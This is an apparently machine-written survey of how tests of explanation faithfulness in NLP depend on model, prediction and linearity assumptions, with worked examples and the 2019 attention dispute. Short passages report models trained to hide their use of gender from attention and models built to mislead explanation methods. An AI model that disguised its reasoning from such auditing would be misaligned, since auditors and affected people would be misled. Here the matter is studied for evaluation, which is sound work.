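# The model, prediction and linearity assumptions behind tests of explanation faithfulness

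## What a faithfulness test assumes

In research on explaining machine-learning models, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a model's decision. These models are mostly language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and then classify texts, answer questions or write. A network performs so many arithmetic operations to turn its input into an output that nobody can find the reason for a decision just by looking at them. Researchers have developed many methods for producing explanations and many tests of whether those explanations are faithful. The tests often disagree, partly because they make different assumptions about how a model's reasoning shows in its behaviour.

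Plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, is separate from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst case. Developers can also produce such explanations deliberately. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) recounts a study in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to give almost no visible weight to "he" and "she" while still using gender to decide. American lenders who turn down a consumer credit application must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender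 actually considered or scored, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes.

### The forms an explanation can take

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the film review "a sometimes tedious film" as an example. Suppose a model labels this review negative with a probability of 0.80. (This and the other numbers for the review are illustrative, not measurements.) That probability is the score, which is the number the model gives to the output being explained. An evaluator who changes the review keeps the label fixed, so the score of "a film" is the probability the model gives to "negative" for that text, whichever label it would choose.

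An explanation of the decision can take several forms.

- An attribution gives each input word a number for its importance. One way to get the numbers is to delete each word in turn and record how far the score falls. If "a sometimes film" scores 0.50 and "a tedious film" scores 0.95, then "tedious" gets 0.30 and "sometimes" gets −0.15. Drawn as colours over the text, an attribution is a heat map.
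- A rationale selects a set of words as the basis of the decision, without numbers: here, perhaps, just "tedious". Evaluators often make a rationale out of an attribution by keeping the few words with the highest numbers.
- A surrogate model is a simple model offered as an explanation of a complex one, such as the rule "if the review contains *tedious*, *dull* or *boring*, answer negative".
- A self-explanation is a text in which a language model states the reasons for its own answer: "The review is negative because the writer found the film tedious." The model may write it after the answer or, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, step by step before the answer.

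All four could describe the same decision, and all four could be wrong about it.

### Why every test needs a proxy

A faithfulness test can't compare an explanation directly with the model's reasoning, because there is no record of that reasoning in a form that anyone could compare with "because of the word *tedious*". Ju and colleagues observe that the calculation itself is accessible and only too complicated for people to understand, although papers in the field often call a model's reasoning inaccessible. Anyone who has the model's files can log every operation. As Lyu and colleagues remark, even a copy of all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would mean nothing to any reader. A direct comparison would need a true account of the calculation at the level of words and reasons, which is what the explanation is supposed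 to supply.

Human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to train or grade against. People can judge only whether an explanation resembles the reasons they would have had themselves, and the model may have used others. Ju and colleagues trained a model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about reading passages, and then replaced the questions with empty text. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of the cases. A faithful explanation of this model would often have to leave out the question, and human graders would mark it down because most people would name the question among their reasons for choosing an answer.

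Measuring whether explanations make users better at their work does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model decided.

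Evaluators can observe only inputs, predictions, scores and explanations. They compare these and use the result as a proxy for faithfulness, which they cannot measure directly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that these proxies rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so verdicts can vary with the task and the model.

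### The three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the existing tests by their assumptions in an opinion piece for the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They found three assumptions and drew corollaries from each.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. It has two corollaries. An explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions (corollary 1.1). An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from those of the model it explains (corollary 1.2). The second corollary applies most directly to surrogate models, since they make decisions of their own.

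The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs (corollary 2).

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that the parts contribute independently of each other. Its corollary, corollary 3, is that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. The corollaries of the model and prediction assumptions instead describe ways an explanation can fail.

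In these statements, Jacovi and Goldberg were describing other researchers' working definitions of faithfulness rather than setting out their own. They left discussion of the assumptions' validity to future work, "by us or others", and wrote in a footnote that the linearity assumption had come under justified scrutiny and that they did not necessarily endorse it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they later called the requirement of faithfulness itself "vague and incomplete" and recast it as an accurate attribution of causality to the model. A test that conforms to one of the 2020 assumptions therefore follows common practice, but this isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

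### Two directions in every "if and only if"

An "if and only if" joins two claims that can be true or false separately. For the model assumption they are:

- same reasoning, so same predictions;
- same predictions, so same reasoning.

It is mostly safe to assume that models that reason the same way make the same predictions. If reasoning means the whole path from input to output, this holds almost by definition, because the prediction is the end of that path. The assumption can fail only in edge cases. Two models might both add up the sentiment words in a review and compare the total with a threshold, yet disagree on a borderline review because their thresholds differ. Whether they reason alike then depends on how finely one describes the reasoning, and Jacovi and Goldberg raise the question of how to compare reasoning processes without settling it. A model that picks its answers partly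 at random can also produce two different answers from identical calculations.

The claim that two models must reason in the same way if they make the same predictions is the contested half of the model assumption. Lyu and colleagues reject it with the example of sorting algorithms. One program inserts each item into its place and another splits the list and merges the sorted pieces, but both return the same result for every possible list. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that two scientific models can match a phenomenon's outputs perfectly even if only one shares its internal structure, because agreement in behaviour "fixes nothing about agreement in structure".

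In practice the evidence is even weaker, because evaluators see two models agree only on a test set, not on all possible inputs. If "tedious" and "sometimes" always appear together in the test reviews, a model that relies on one word and a model that relies on the other will agree on every review.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defended the contested half in 2017, proposing as an axiom for attributions that two models with equal outputs on all inputs should receive identical explanations. Lyu and colleagues do not accept this as a necessary condition for faithfulness. The axiom is reasonable if an explanation is meant to show how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, since two models with equal outputs share that dependence. It is hard to justify as a condition for faithfulness, which, as defined above, concerns how the model arrived at its outputs.

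The two corollaries of the model assumption rely on different halves of it. Suppose that the rule list from the example labels "never tedious, always fun" negative because it contains the word "tedious", and that the model labels it positive. If the rule list reasoned as the model does, it would have given the same label, so it does not describe the model's reasoning, at least for this review. This argument uses only the half of the assumption that the same reasoning leads to the same predictions, and the verdict "unfaithful" is well supported.

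Suppose two models give every review the same label, but an attribution method scores "tedious" highest for one model and "film" highest for the other. To conclude that the method is unfaithful, one has to assume that models with the same predictions reason the same way, so at least one of the attributions must be wrong. Without that assumption, each attribution may be correct for its own model.

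So although both corollaries come from the same assumption, corollary 1.2 can show that an explanation is unfaithful, while corollary 1.1 cannot without further support. Disagreement with the model is stronger evidence against a surrogate than agreement is in its favour. Even if the rule list agreed with the model on every review, we could conclude that it reasons like the model only by assuming that the same predictions imply the same reasoning.

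The prediction assumption also makes two claims. The first, that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions, is fairly safe, though less so than its counterpart for whole models, because near a threshold a very small difference in the calculation can change the decision. The second, that similar decisions come from similar reasoning, is contested, and corollary 2 depends on it. Lyu and colleagues imagine two pictures of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. A model may recognise the first by the body and the second by the ears, with about equal confidence. The same could happen with text. The model might label "a sometimes tedious film" negative because of "tedious", and "an occasionally tedious film" negative because of "occasionally". A faithful method would then have to explain the two decisions differently, and under corollary 2 it would count as unfaithful for doing so.

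Jacovi and Goldberg say the prediction assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a disproof takes a few well-chosen cases and a proof might take the entire input space. They are right about the number of cases, but each case counts against the explanation only if similar decisions imply similar reasoning. They also require explanations of dissimilar decisions to be dissimilar. This requirement relies only on the safer half of the assumption, that if the decisions differ, the reasoning must have differed somewhere.

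### Why "additive" is more exact than "linear"

The linearity assumption also contains two claims, one much stronger than the other. The first and weaker claim is that some words matter more than others. A test that removes the most important words depends on this claim, because otherwise there would be no such words to remove. The claim is hard to doubt for most reviews and most models.

The second claim, independence, is strong, and the four-word review can violate it. The full review scores 0.80. Removing "sometimes" raises the score to 0.95, and removing "tedious" instead lowers it to 0.50. If "a film", without either word, also scores 0.50, then removing "sometimes" has no effect once "tedious" is gone.

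| Review | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.80 |
| a tedious film | 0.95 |
| a sometimes film | 0.50 |
| a film | 0.50 |

"Sometimes" lowers the score by 0.15 when "tedious" is present, because it softens the complaint, but changes nothing when "tedious" is absent. An attribution assigns one number to each word, and no single number for "sometimes" is right in both settings. Starting from "a film", adding "tedious" alone raises the score by 0.45, adding "sometimes" alone raises it by 0, and adding both raises it by 0.30. The difference of −0.15 between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction. The deletion numbers from the example have the same problem, since 0.30 for "tedious" and −0.15 for "sometimes" add up to 0.15, while deleting both words lowers the score by 0.30.

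What independence demands is that no such remainder exists, and the word for that is additive. A model is additive if its score is a constant plus one separate contribution from each input part:

score = c + g₁(part 1) + g₂(part 2) + … + gₙ(part n)

A linear model meets a stricter condition than an additive one, because each contribution must be proportional to the value of its part. The two conditions are equivalent when a word can only be present or absent. They differ when the parts take a range of values, like the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. The model is then still additive if each part's contribution follows a curve that does not depend on the other parts, and a heat map does not require that curve to be a straight line.

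The word "independent" can also mislead, because it has a statistical meaning. Lyu and colleagues object to the assumption because features can be correlated, but additivity is a property of the model's score, not of the texts it reads. A model can add a fixed amount for "tedious" and another for "dull" even if the two words appear together in thousands of reviews, though the correlation makes it harder to find out what each word does.

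Whether features interact also depends on which score is used. Consider a model that adds 1 to the log-odds of "negative" for each complaint it finds, where the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Starting from even odds, the first complaint raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 and the second raises it from 0.73 to 0.88. The complaints contribute equally and independently to the log-odds, but the second seems to matter less when measured in probability because the first is there. Anyone who reports an interaction, or the absence of one, should say which scale they used.

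### Reading a test in four steps

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form, in which a test consists of the comparisons it makes, a rule for assessing the model's response to each of them, and a way of combining the assessments into one number. All of this is relative to a claim about the model that the evaluator attaches to the explanation. With one step added for the link between behaviour and reasoning, their scheme becomes a way to read any test of faithfulness:

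1. Claim: which statement about the model does the evaluator read off the explanation?
2. Comparison: which inputs, models or predictions does the evaluator set side by side?
3. Failure: which result would count against the explanation?
4. Premise: which assumption connects that result with the model's reasoning, and in which direction?

A faithfulness test must first assume what an explanation claims, because the explanation's form does not settle this. The rationale "tedious" could mean that the decision depends on this word, or that the word alone is enough for the decision. To check dependence, an evaluator deletes the word and sees whether the score falls. To check that the word is enough, the evaluator deletes everything else and sees whether the score stays high. The standard versions of these two erasure tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark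 for rationales by DeYoung and colleagues. Attributions are just as ambiguous. Their numbers may be meant to predict how far the score will move, to rank the words, or only to pick out the top few. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the choice matters: any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion, which checks attributions against score changes, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

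The test for dependence compares the model's scores for "a sometimes tedious film" and "a sometimes film", here given illustrative values of 0.80 and 0.50. The explanation fails the test if the score hardly changes. Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. They argue that an explanation loses information because it approximates the model's reasoning, so some input will always expose a difference, and a search for counterexamples will eventually reject every method. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. A test result should therefore be a measured amount on a stated set of inputs.

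The premise is the step most easily overlooked in published results. The deletion test assumes that "tedious" contributes to the score independently of the other words. If the review were "a dull, tedious film", deleting "tedious" might not change the score, because "dull" is enough by itself, and the test would count "tedious" as irrelevant even though the model had used it. The test also assumes, separately from the three assumptions, that any change in the score comes from losing the deleted word. But "a sometimes film" is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, and the score may fall because the phrase is odd rather than because "tedious" is gone.

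A failed test therefore shows only that the explanation and the test's premise cannot both be right. The better supported the premise is, the more strongly the failure counts against the explanation. Lyu and colleagues make this point about robustness tests, which expect an explanation to stay similar when the input changes slightly and the decision stays the same. They note that an unstable explanation may be unfaithful, or may faithfully describe unstable reasoning. The dispute about attention weights, the numbers a model uses to weigh words against each other as it combines them, was also largely about premises. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that quite different weights often gave essentially the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that no trained model had produced those alternative weights.

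An evaluator can avoid the premise by making a weaker claim. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour for a particular input. Under this definition, the scores are enough to establish whether an explanation is faithful, and step four adds nothing. But the result then applies only to behaviour, and an evaluator who also reports that the explanation shows how the model reasoned is relying on the premise again.

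*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates explanations that can simulate the model's output from attributions. Evaluators test the first kind by how well it approximates the model, and the second by changing the parts of the input with high attribution and observing the output. For surrogates, the first test measures fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate makes the same decision as the model. For explanations that make no decisions, an observer can use them to predict the model's decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that Jacovi and Goldberg's framework under-specifies the operational details, and proposes the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This benefit is usually called simulatability.

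Other tests change the model or its input. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which changes its predictions, and requires the explanation to change too. Another, for self-explanations, inserts a word into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions that word if the answer changes. Researchers can also build a model or a task so that they know the reasoning in advance.

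The table gives the assumption behind a negative verdict, and adds the one behind a positive verdict where evaluators commonly draw one.

| Test | What counts as failure | Assumption and direction | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that predict alike | The method explains them differently | Model assumption: same predictions, so same reasoning | Two models can reach equal outputs by different routes |
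| Random weights | The explanation stays the same although the predictions change | Model assumption: same reasoning, so same predictions | An explanation that does change may still be wrong |
| Fidelity of a surrogate | The surrogate decides differently from the model | Model assumption: same reasoning, so same predictions. For praise: same predictions, so same reasoning | A surrogate can copy the decisions for other reasons |
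| Simulatability | The explanation does not help an observer predict the model | Model assumption, in the same directions as for fidelity | The explanation may give the answer away, or the observer may misread it |
| Robustness | Explanations differ although inputs and decisions are similar | Prediction assumption: similar decisions, so similar reasoning | The model may rely on different words in two similar sentences |
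| Inserted word (self-explanations) | The word changes the answer and the explanation omits it | Prediction assumption: similar reasoning, so similar decisions | The test may measure only whether answer and explanation are consistent |
| Erasure | The score hardly moves without the important words, or falls when only they remain | Linearity assumption: unequal importance and independence | Words interact or back each other up; shortened sentences are out-of-distribution inputs |
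| Sums of attributions | The sums do not match the score changes when several words go | Linearity assumption: independence, in the strict sense of additivity | Any interaction leaves a gap, even if each number is right for its word alone |
| Models whose reasoning is known | The explanation misses the known reason | None of the three; the result has to carry over to ordinary models | Purpose-built models and tasks are simpler than real ones |

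## Comparing explanations of models that predict alike

An evaluator can test an explanation method by applying it to two models that make the same predictions. Different explanations count against the method if models with the same predictions also reason in the same way. That condition is the contested half of the model assumption. The best-known use of this test is the 2019 dispute about attention weights, in which the two sides disagreed about what counts as a second model and what a difference between explanations would prove.

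### Running the comparison

The evaluator needs a second model that predicts like the original, and there are several ways to get one:

- Train the same kind of network again from a new random seed, the number that fixes its starting weights and the order of its training examples.
- Train a new network, often a smaller one, to reproduce the original's outputs. Researchers call this distillation.
- Train a new network to reproduce the outputs while making its explanations as different as possible. In this setting, researchers call that adversarial training.
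- Change numbers inside the trained model and keep the changes that leave its output almost as it was.

The next step is to check that the two models' predictions agree. Comparing labels is too coarse, because a model that gives "negative" a probability of 0.51 assigns the same label as one that gives it 0.99. Total variation distance is a finer measure, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. With two labels, it equals the absolute difference in the probability of "negative", so probabilities of 0.80 and 0.78 are 0.02 apart.

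The evaluator then explains the same output of both models, on the same inputs and with the same settings, and measures how far the explanations differ. For attributions the usual measure is a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers follow the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. For weights that add up to 1, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

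JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m), with m = (α + β)/2

Here KL(α ‖ m) is the sum of αᵢ ln(αᵢ/mᵢ) over all the words. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69) when they fall on entirely different words. If one model puts 0.9 of its weight on the first word of a two-word text and the other puts 0.9 on the second, the divergence is 0.37.

No particular value of these measures separates "same" from "different", so the evaluator also needs a baseline for how much explanations differ between models that nobody tried to make different. Retraining with several seeds provides one.

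### What attention weights are

The models in the 2019 dispute were mostly BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions. At each position t the network produces a list of numbers, the hidden state hₜ, which represents the word there mixed with some of its context. An attention layer then computes a weight αₜ for each position. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The model forms the weighted sum of the hidden states and calculates its prediction from that sum alone:

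score = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

where θ is a list of learned numbers and σ turns the result into a probability. For "a sometimes tedious film" the weights might be 0.05, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.10. It is tempting to read them as an attribution and say that the model called the review negative mainly because of "tedious". They come with the prediction at no extra cost, and they are part of the actual calculation.

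In the formula, the score depends on the weights only through the sum of αₜ(θ · hₜ), so very different weights can give nearly the same score. Suppose the four values of θ · hₜ are 1.3, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.4, because the BiLSTM has already carried the evidence from "tedious" into the hidden states of the neighbouring words. Then the score lies between 0.79 and 0.82 whatever the weights are, even if all the weight goes to "film".

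### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* tested for two properties that one might expect of faithful attention weights. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

For the first property, Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a word's representation changes slightly. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the BiLSTM, τ averaged 0.37 on the IMDb film reviews, and 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. A simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging reached about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weak agreement, because each of its hidden states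 may contain information from any word in the text, while the heat map shows that state's weight on just one word.

Jain and Wallace found that gradients and the effects of deleting single words generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the BiLSTM's attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter later called this part of the work convincing and directed their reply at the rest. Gradients are not a true account of the model's reasoning either, and Jain and Wallace did not claim they were.

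The remaining experiments changed the attention weights of trained models while holding everything else fixed. In one, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts with a large weight on one word, the output hardly changed. In the other, they searched for the weights farthest from the original that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value, or within 0.05 for question answering. For one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste", while the search found weights concentrated on "was". Both gave a score of 0.01 for "positive". The divergence between the original weights and those found by the search was often close to its maximum of 0.69. Changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital notes of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes are nearly decisive.

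Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this procedure does not produce a second model. In a trained model, the attention weights are computed by a component trained together with the rest, but the search bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged both difficulties in their discussion, noting that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention component and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations.

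Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four experiments. The table gives most of the results as F1, a measure of classification quality whose maximum is 1. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews, and the diabetes and anemia tasks use hospital discharge notes.

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
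| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM trained as an adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

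Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with the same attention weight at every position. This lowered F1 only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, and by even less on two news datasets. When a model does almost as well without learned attention, being able to change its attention weights is weak evidence about whether attention can explain a model that needs it. They therefore dropped the news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

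They also trained eight more models with different seeds to see how much attention varies from the seed alone. It varied surprisingly little on SST but widely on hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which made the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found on those notes less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights and 0.888 with its own learned weights. They took this as evidence that trained attention captures some word importance that does not depend on the particular model. The result shows that the weights are useful to a second network, but an attribution can identify the informative words in a review and still misdescribe how the first network used them.

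For the last experiment they trained a whole adversarial model, which supplied the second model missing from the earlier work. Its training minimised

TVD(adversary's scores, original's scores) − λ KL(adversary's attention ‖ original's attention)

where TVD is the total variation distance and a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. With λ = 0 on IMDb, the new model only had to copy the scores, and its attention stayed close to the original's, at a divergence of 0.043. With λ = 0.0008 the divergence rose to 0.405, while the scores were on average 0.014 away from the original's and F1 was 0.906. Over most of the datasets, attention could move a long way before the predictions suffered much. On SST it could move almost without limit.

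Models that predict alike but have different attention do exist, as Jain and Wallace had supposed. But at a given divergence they preserved the predictions less well than weights chosen separately for each text, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier effect "a considerable exaggeration". The simple network also performed poorly with the adversary's weights. On IMDb it reached an F1 of only 0.700 with them, compared with 0.863 with equal weights, although the adversary itself reached 0.905. Anemia was an exception, but there the adversary's attention had stayed closer to the original.

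This last result shows that the adversary's attention weights do not mark informative words, but they may still describe the adversary accurately. A BiLSTM can move evidence about "tedious" to the position of "film" and attend to it there. The weight on "film" then accurately shows where the model got its evidence, even though a network that sees only the word "film" would find no evidence at that position. Training also pushed the adversary to differ internally from the original, so it is especially unlikely to reason in the same way. Calling attention unfaithful because these two models have different weights therefore relies on the model assumption where there is most reason to doubt it.

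Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights point to the hidden states that carry the most information about the output. They grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weight and estimated how much the states at each rank reveal about the model's output. For BiLSTMs with additive attention, the variant Wiegreffe and Pinter had used, higher-ranked states were generally more informative, even after adversarial training. The ranking was unreliable where the weights were nearly equal. These results support reading attention weights as describing hidden states. Relating the weights to words also requires knowing which words each state contains, which the heat map does not show.

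Attention is still used as an explanation. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists attention-based tools among the current methods for several kinds of transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers have many layers of attention, whereas these BiLSTMs have one, so neither side's numbers apply directly to transformers.

### Two words that always occur together

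Two models can make the same predictions and still have different correct explanations. Suppose that in a collection of film reviews "tedious" and "overlong" always occur together. Model A gives "negative" a score of 0.90 if the review contains "tedious" and 0.20 otherwise. Model B does the same with "overlong". Both words are equally predictive in training, so the random seed could determine which one a model learns to use.

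| Review | Model A | Model B | In the collection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tedious, overlong film | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes |
| a film | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |
| a tedious film | 0.90 | 0.20 | no |
| an overlong film | 0.20 | 0.90 | no |

Models A and B give exactly the same output for every review in the collection. Deleting each word of "a tedious, overlong film" in turn gives an attribution of 0.70 to "tedious" for model A and to "overlong" for model B, and 0 to every other word. Both attributions are correct, but their correlation over the four words is −0.33, so an evaluator who relies on the model assumption would reject the method.

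A method that ignores the model and gives 0.35 to each of the two negative words produces identical attributions for A and B. Their correlation is 1, so the method passes, even though its attributions are wrong for both models. The comparison therefore gives a better result to this method than to the one that detected a real difference between A and B.

An evaluator who suspects such a pair of words can write reviews that contain only one of them, as in the last two rows of the table, and compare the models' scores. If the scores differ, the models did not predict alike in the relevant sense, and the difference between the explanations no longer counts against the method. This check is worth running before the explanations are compared, using the words on which they are most likely to disagree. Agreement on these extra reviews makes the test stronger, though no set of reviews can cover every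 sentence someone might write.

### Agreement on every possible input

Two models can work differently even if they agree on all inputs, which is a much stronger condition than agreeing on a test set. The sorting programs of Lyu and colleagues are an example. On the list 4, 1, 3, 2, the program that inserts each number into its place compares 1 with 3. The program that merges first sorts the halves into 1, 4 and 2, 3, then combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. It takes 1 because 1 is less than 2, and never compares 1 with 3. The statement "3 comes after 1 because the program compared them" is therefore true only of the first program, although both programs return the same result for every list.

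Lyu and colleagues direct the example at implementation invariance, the axiom that models with equal outputs on all inputs should receive identical attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated it with a pair of small networks, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

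The networks f and g give the same output for every input. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal, so the outputs are too. If x₁ is below 1, both networks output 0. No set of outputs could therefore reveal which network produced it, even though f subtracts 1 after its first ReLU and g subtracts it before.

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral starting point, here (0, 0), to the input. The output is flat along the first half of the line, then rises with x₁ and falls with x₂ at the same rate. For both networks, the attributions are therefore half of 3, or 1.5, for x₁ and half of −1, or −0.5, for x₂.

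DeepLIFT, an earlier method, works backwards through the network and passes on shares of the total change at each step. In g the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, with 2 coming from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The output rises by the same amount, so the attributions are 2 and −1. In f the inner sum rises from −1 to 1, with 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, but the output rises only half as much, so the contributions are halved to 1.5 and −0.5. DeepLIFT thus gives different attributions for two equal functions, as does layer-wise relevance propagation, which also works backwards through the layers.

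Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect. In their view, attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, which does not involve the implementation. Training could arrive at either set of weights by chance, and they do not want attributions to depend on which one it reaches. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) similarly argues that without the requirement, attributions might carry information about the model's architecture.

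But an explanation that is meant to be faithful to the process perhaps should contain such information. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network". DeepLIFT's different answers for f and g show that its numbers depend on something besides the outputs, but they do not prove that it describes the logic correctly.

Any method that uses only a model's outputs satisfies implementation invariance. If two models give the same output for every input, such a method returns the same explanation for both, provided that any random choices it makes are also the same. Examples include deleting words and SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Gradients also satisfy implementation invariance, because the slope of a function does not depend on how a network computes it. Passing this test is therefore no evidence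 about whether these methods capture the model's process.

Two models that agree on a test set can still get different explanations. The deletion method gave different results for models A and B because it uses their scores on reviews with one word removed, and the models disagree on those reviews. So the significance of a published claim that a method "gives the same explanation for equivalent models" depends on which inputs the models agree on. If they agree on all inputs, the result may follow from the definition of the method. If they agree only on a test set, any difference between their explanations may reflect a real difference between the models.

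### Models built to mislead explanation methods

Some researchers have built models that predict like an ordinary model on ordinary inputs but contain an extra part that distorts what an explanation method measures. The resulting attributions are meaningless, and the work is often cited as evidence against such methods. Ju and colleagues reply that these attacks succeed only if people use the method without looking at the model's structure. They see no compelling reason to ignore the structure, and someone who knows it would notice the extra part.

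The reply is convincing for developers who examine their own models, but it helps outside auditors less, because they may have access only to the outputs. As evidence about faithfulness, these constructions differ from the comparisons above in that the researchers know what the extra part does. They can tell from this that the explanation is wrong, which they could not tell from the matching predictions alone.

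### A student model as the second model

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, measured how closely explanations agree between models trained to predict alike. They took networks that predict the next word of a text and replaced the final layer with a small classifier for one grammatical property, such as whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine. They then distilled a shallower "student" from each network and correlated the attributions for the two. They argued that a student trained to mimic the original as far as possible should have a similar decision mechanism.

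They called this the test of model consistency. They also ran a test of input consistency, which relies on the prediction assumption. This test keeps the model the same and changes the sentence, for example by replacing "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy" in a sentence that leads up to "she". Since the genders stay the same, the attributions should too.

They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. The table shows average correlations on the Winobias sentences for which the model predicted a feminine pronoun. In these sentences, one person is female and the other male. The QRNN is a recurrent network related to the LSTM.

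| Network | Method | Changed sentence | Student model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradients | 0.447 | 0.082 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.560 | 0.071 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.735 | 0.435 |
| QRNN | Gradients | 0.566 | 0.212 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| QRNN | Integrated gradients | 0.499 | 0.303 |
| Transformer | Gradients | 0.545 | 0.104 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.775 | 0.656 |
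| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.542 | 0.310 |

Changing the model altered the attributions more than changing the sentence did, and the size of the change to the network does not explain this. The LSTM and QRNN students had one layer fewer than their originals and lost less than 20% of the parameters. The Transformer went from 16 layers to 4 and lost 61% of its parameters, yet SmoothGrad on the Transformer gave by far the highest correlation.

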